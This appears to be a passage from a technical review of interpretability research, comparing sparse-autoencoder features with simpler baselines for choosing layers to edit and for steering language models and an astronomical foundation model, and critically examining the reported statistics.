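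For models that process images as well as text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. Tracing did better on four of five measures, but three of those gains were less than half a point, and the last three layers are a weak baseline. The study's own method, which picks layers separately for each input, beat tracing on three of the five measures.

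### Features for choosing layers and for filtering an edit

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, used SAE features in two ways within one editing pipeline. To improve the number theory performance of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 34-layer model, they first fine-tuned it on 3,865 number theory problems with LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that learns a low-rank change to each weight matrix. The difference between the new and old weights, $\Delta W$, is the edit.

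They then scored each layer by its most specialised feature. For feature $j$ in layer $\ell$, they divided its average activation on number theory by its average activation on other subjects:

$$\mathrm{SP}(\ell) = \max_j \frac{\bar f_{\ell j}^{\,\text{target}}}{\bar f_{\ell j}^{\,\text{other}} + 10^{-6}}.$$

They added $\alpha\,\Delta W$, with $\alpha = 0.8$, to the original weights of the fourteen layers that scored at least 4, and left the other layers unchanged. In the other version, they kept only the part of $\Delta W$ along the directions of number theory features.

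The table gives the results on 540 number theory problems. The z-score is the gain in accuracy over the original model divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.96 counts as significant. The last column covers seven areas of mathematics.

| Edit | Layers changed | z-score | Areas with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole edit, every layer | 34 | +0.13 | 0 |
| Whole edit, SAE score of at least 3.5 | 17 | +2.33 | 6 |
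| Whole edit, SAE score of at least 4 | 14 | +3.41 | 5 |
| Whole edit, SAE score of at least 4.5 | 11 | +0.73 | 0 |
| Whole edit, seven high-scoring layers | 7 | +2.02 | 1 |
| Whole edit, layers 17 to 27 | 11 | +2.59 | 3 |
| Filtered edit, 16,384 features per layer | 14 | +1.50 | 0 |
| Filtered edit, 262,144 features per layer | 14 | +0.79 | 0 |

Editing the 14 chosen layers raised accuracy from 29.6% to 39.4%, while the same edit in all 34 layers reached only 30.0%. Lei and colleagues tried more than 30 configurations, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. But its p-value of 0.0007 would still be about 0.02 after multiplying by 30 to account for the many configurations.

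It is less clear whether the improvement is due to the SAE scores, because the hand-picked block of layers 17 to 27 did nearly as well. The gap between +2.59 and +3.41 is about two percentage points of accuracy, or 13 problems out of 540, which is within sampling error. There was also no comparison with 14 randomly chosen layers.

The scores also don't seem to rank layers by usefulness. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.5 removed only layers 14, 15 and 24, which had barely passed, and the gain almost disappeared. Lei and colleagues conclude that those three layers carry essential computation, but the set of seven high-scoring layers also lacked them and still reached +2.02. The experiment is good evidence that editing some layers can work better than editing all of them, but weaker evidence that features are the best way to choose which layers to edit.

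Filtering the edit through features kept between 2% and 3.5% of its size. Lei and colleagues explain this geometrically. An SAE's directions describe how activations vary, while $\Delta W$ changes how a layer turns inputs into outputs. The useful part of that change need not lie along the directions of the features that are active on number theory. They acknowledge that the measured loss is consistent with this explanation but doesn't independently confirm it.

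The number of directions may be explanation enough. The label "rank-3" on the reported filtered edits suggests that each kept three directions. The model's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and projecting a matrix onto three random directions would keep about $\sqrt{3/2560}$, or 3.4%, of its size. A loss this large is therefore no sign that SAE features are worse than other directions. (The formula printed for the projection also gives a single number where it should give a matrix, so the exact operation is uncertain.)

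Filtering also made the edit far weaker. It removed 98% of the edit, so the multiplier $\alpha$, which was 0.7, would have needed to be almost 50 times larger to compensate. A fairer test would rescale the filtered edit to the original size and compare it with an equally large edit filtered through random directions. Without that test, we can't tell whether the filtered edit pointed the wrong way or was too small.

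These results cover one model and mainly one subject. When Lei and colleagues targeted counting and probability, whose features were spread over 18 layers, they saw only marginal effects. An edit learned from 20,000 problems in mixed areas of mathematics had a z-score of only +0.46 on number theory. Adding the number theory and probability edits together, each at full strength, cut algebra accuracy from 61.3% to about 50%.

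### Steering with features against simple baselines

Steering tests a direction more directly because it leaves the weights unchanged. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of making a model bring up a given concept. The concepts came from automatic labels of SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

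They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
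| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means averages the whole activation vector over each class and steers along the difference between the two averages. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. SAE features did slightly worse than difference in means, a method that subtracts one average from another. Difference in means did better on 58.7% of the concepts, where 50% would be a tie.

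Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE features. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Guo and colleagues' comparison of gradients and probes supported the same conclusion.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the feature gets a low score for failing to produce something it never represented, while the supervised methods learn from texts that match the label.

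### Choosing features by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the main problem is choosing features by the text that activates them. They apply the logit lens to each feature's direction to get the 20 tokens it most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score comes from a single steering test. They strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, they compute

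$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

and the output score is the increase in $P$ over the normal run.

In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse pattern, and few features scored high on both. A layer-8 feature that responded to the word "primary" had an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Steering with a layer-22 feature for hair, which had an output score of 0.81, produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

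Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B on the *AxBench* concepts using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. They got steering scores of 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement on the *AxBench* results of 0.191 and 0.140. But their own rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

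The filtered average also covers only the features that pass the test, whereas the *AxBench* averages for other methods cover every concept. The filter doesn't help someone steer towards a concept whose feature fails. But it uses little compute to screen out features that won't work, and it tests features at high strength, where gradients predict steering effects poorly.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use a similar idea that doesn't require a list of tokens. They amplify a feature and measure how much the average log-probability of the model's top few next tokens changes, in either direction. The table compares steering scores after each kind of selection.

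| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply only 13% to 41%. Some of the improvement may come from how they selected features. They split the features into tiers by change in confidence, measured how well subsets steered the model, and kept the best subset for each SAE, so the steering score influenced the selection.

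### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) responded to *AxBench* by replacing the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they tested how well the share of tokens on which it was active predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

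Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in *AxBench* and well above the original SAE results, but below prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is only approximate, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from *AxBench* without rerunning it on their concepts. Topics that people use as tags may be easier to write about than automatic feature labels, and prompting also did better with them. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a steering strength for each feature separately and kept only the best-matched features, while in practice the user usually picks the concept first. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed when they looked only at how well the answers included the concept, which suggests that easier labels don't explain everything.

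Removing the output-score filter reduced performance only modestly. This complicates the case for choosing features by their effects, since most of the performance here came from matching activations to tags. The filter may have mattered little because the tests used layers 17 and 32 of a 42-layer model, where features with high output scores are more common than in early layers. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not use the method to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the available SAEs.

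### Interpretability and the choice of dictionary

Wang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better. They trained 90 SAEs for three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then used it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They used the accuracy of these predictions as the interpretability score.

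Across the 90 SAEs, the Kendall rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no reliable correlation among the densest.

Wang and colleagues then report that the correlation vanishes for the features that steer best. But the figure they cite, −0.069, is the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from feature selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this correlation could be near zero even if interpretable SAEs still steered better after selection. They also averaged interpretability over the whole SAE instead of scoring only the selected features. Their finding of a weak overall correlation is better supported.

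Results can also change from one SAE to the next for no apparent reason. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied AION-1, a transformer trained on images and catalogue data from sky surveys. One of its inputs is a map that marks where the survey's software detected an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels without changing the image typically changed the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%.

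Kendiukhov tried to undo this damage by adding a direction to the activations in block 6. He compared directions built from 15 SAEs with simpler ones of the same length. He scored each direction by the share of the lost brightness it restored.

| Direction | Share restored |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| SAE features, 15 dictionaries | 26.0 to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
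| Principal components | 68.1 to 73.4% |

Every SAE beat the random direction, but only 2 of the 15 beat the difference in means. For SAEs of the same size and sparsity, changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points. Reconstruction error did not reliably predict steering performance either. The SAE with the lowest error restored 53.5%, while the one that steered best had about three times as much error. A study that tests a single SAE could therefore conclude that SAEs steer better or worse than the difference in means, depending on which SAE it used. These results cover one model and one effect, but they give a reason to doubt small differences in the language-model results too, where most comparisons use one SAE per layer.

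### What successful steering shows

If steering along a direction changes the output, later parts of the model respond to that direction, but the model may never use it to produce the behaviour without steering. Suppose the logit difference is $2u + 3w$, where $u$ varies between prompts and $w$ is always 0 without steering. Adding 1 along $w$ raises the logit difference by 3, while adding 1 along $u$ raises it by only 2. Ablating $w$ would still change nothing in the model's normal answers, because $w$ is already 0 there.

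Steering often pushes the model well outside its normal range. Jørgensen and Hansen fixed a feature at the same value at every token, whatever the text was about, and describe the method as controlled damage. With a feature labelled "alcohol" turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. This is good evidence that the feature's direction promotes talk of alcohol, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when someone asks about wine.

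A method can also score well at steering because it was trained to steer. LoRA and ReFT-r1 steer better than SAE features in *AxBench* because their training rewards the right output. LoRA's added weights steer well even though they were not part of the original model's mechanism. A direction trained to steer may not be part of that mechanism either, and the same is true of the DAS directions that moved the output further than replacing the whole state did.

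Steering at one layer also doesn't show where the model computes something. Kendiukhov notes this limit of his own result, because he added the direction only at block 6. Strong steering can also be unspecific. At higher strengths, even the random direction restored up to 48% of the lost brightness, so he compared the methods at a lower strength fixed in advance.

A failure to steer is equally hard to interpret. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers often had low input and output scores. Such a feature could still be necessary for a behaviour that also requires other features, like one input to an AND gate.

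Researchers need to intervene on ordinary inputs with ordinary values to show that the model normally uses a direction. For AION-1, they could remove the direction from a run with a correct detection map and check whether the brightness estimate falls. For a language model, an interchange intervention along the direction would test the same thing. Steering can suggest which directions are worth testing this way.
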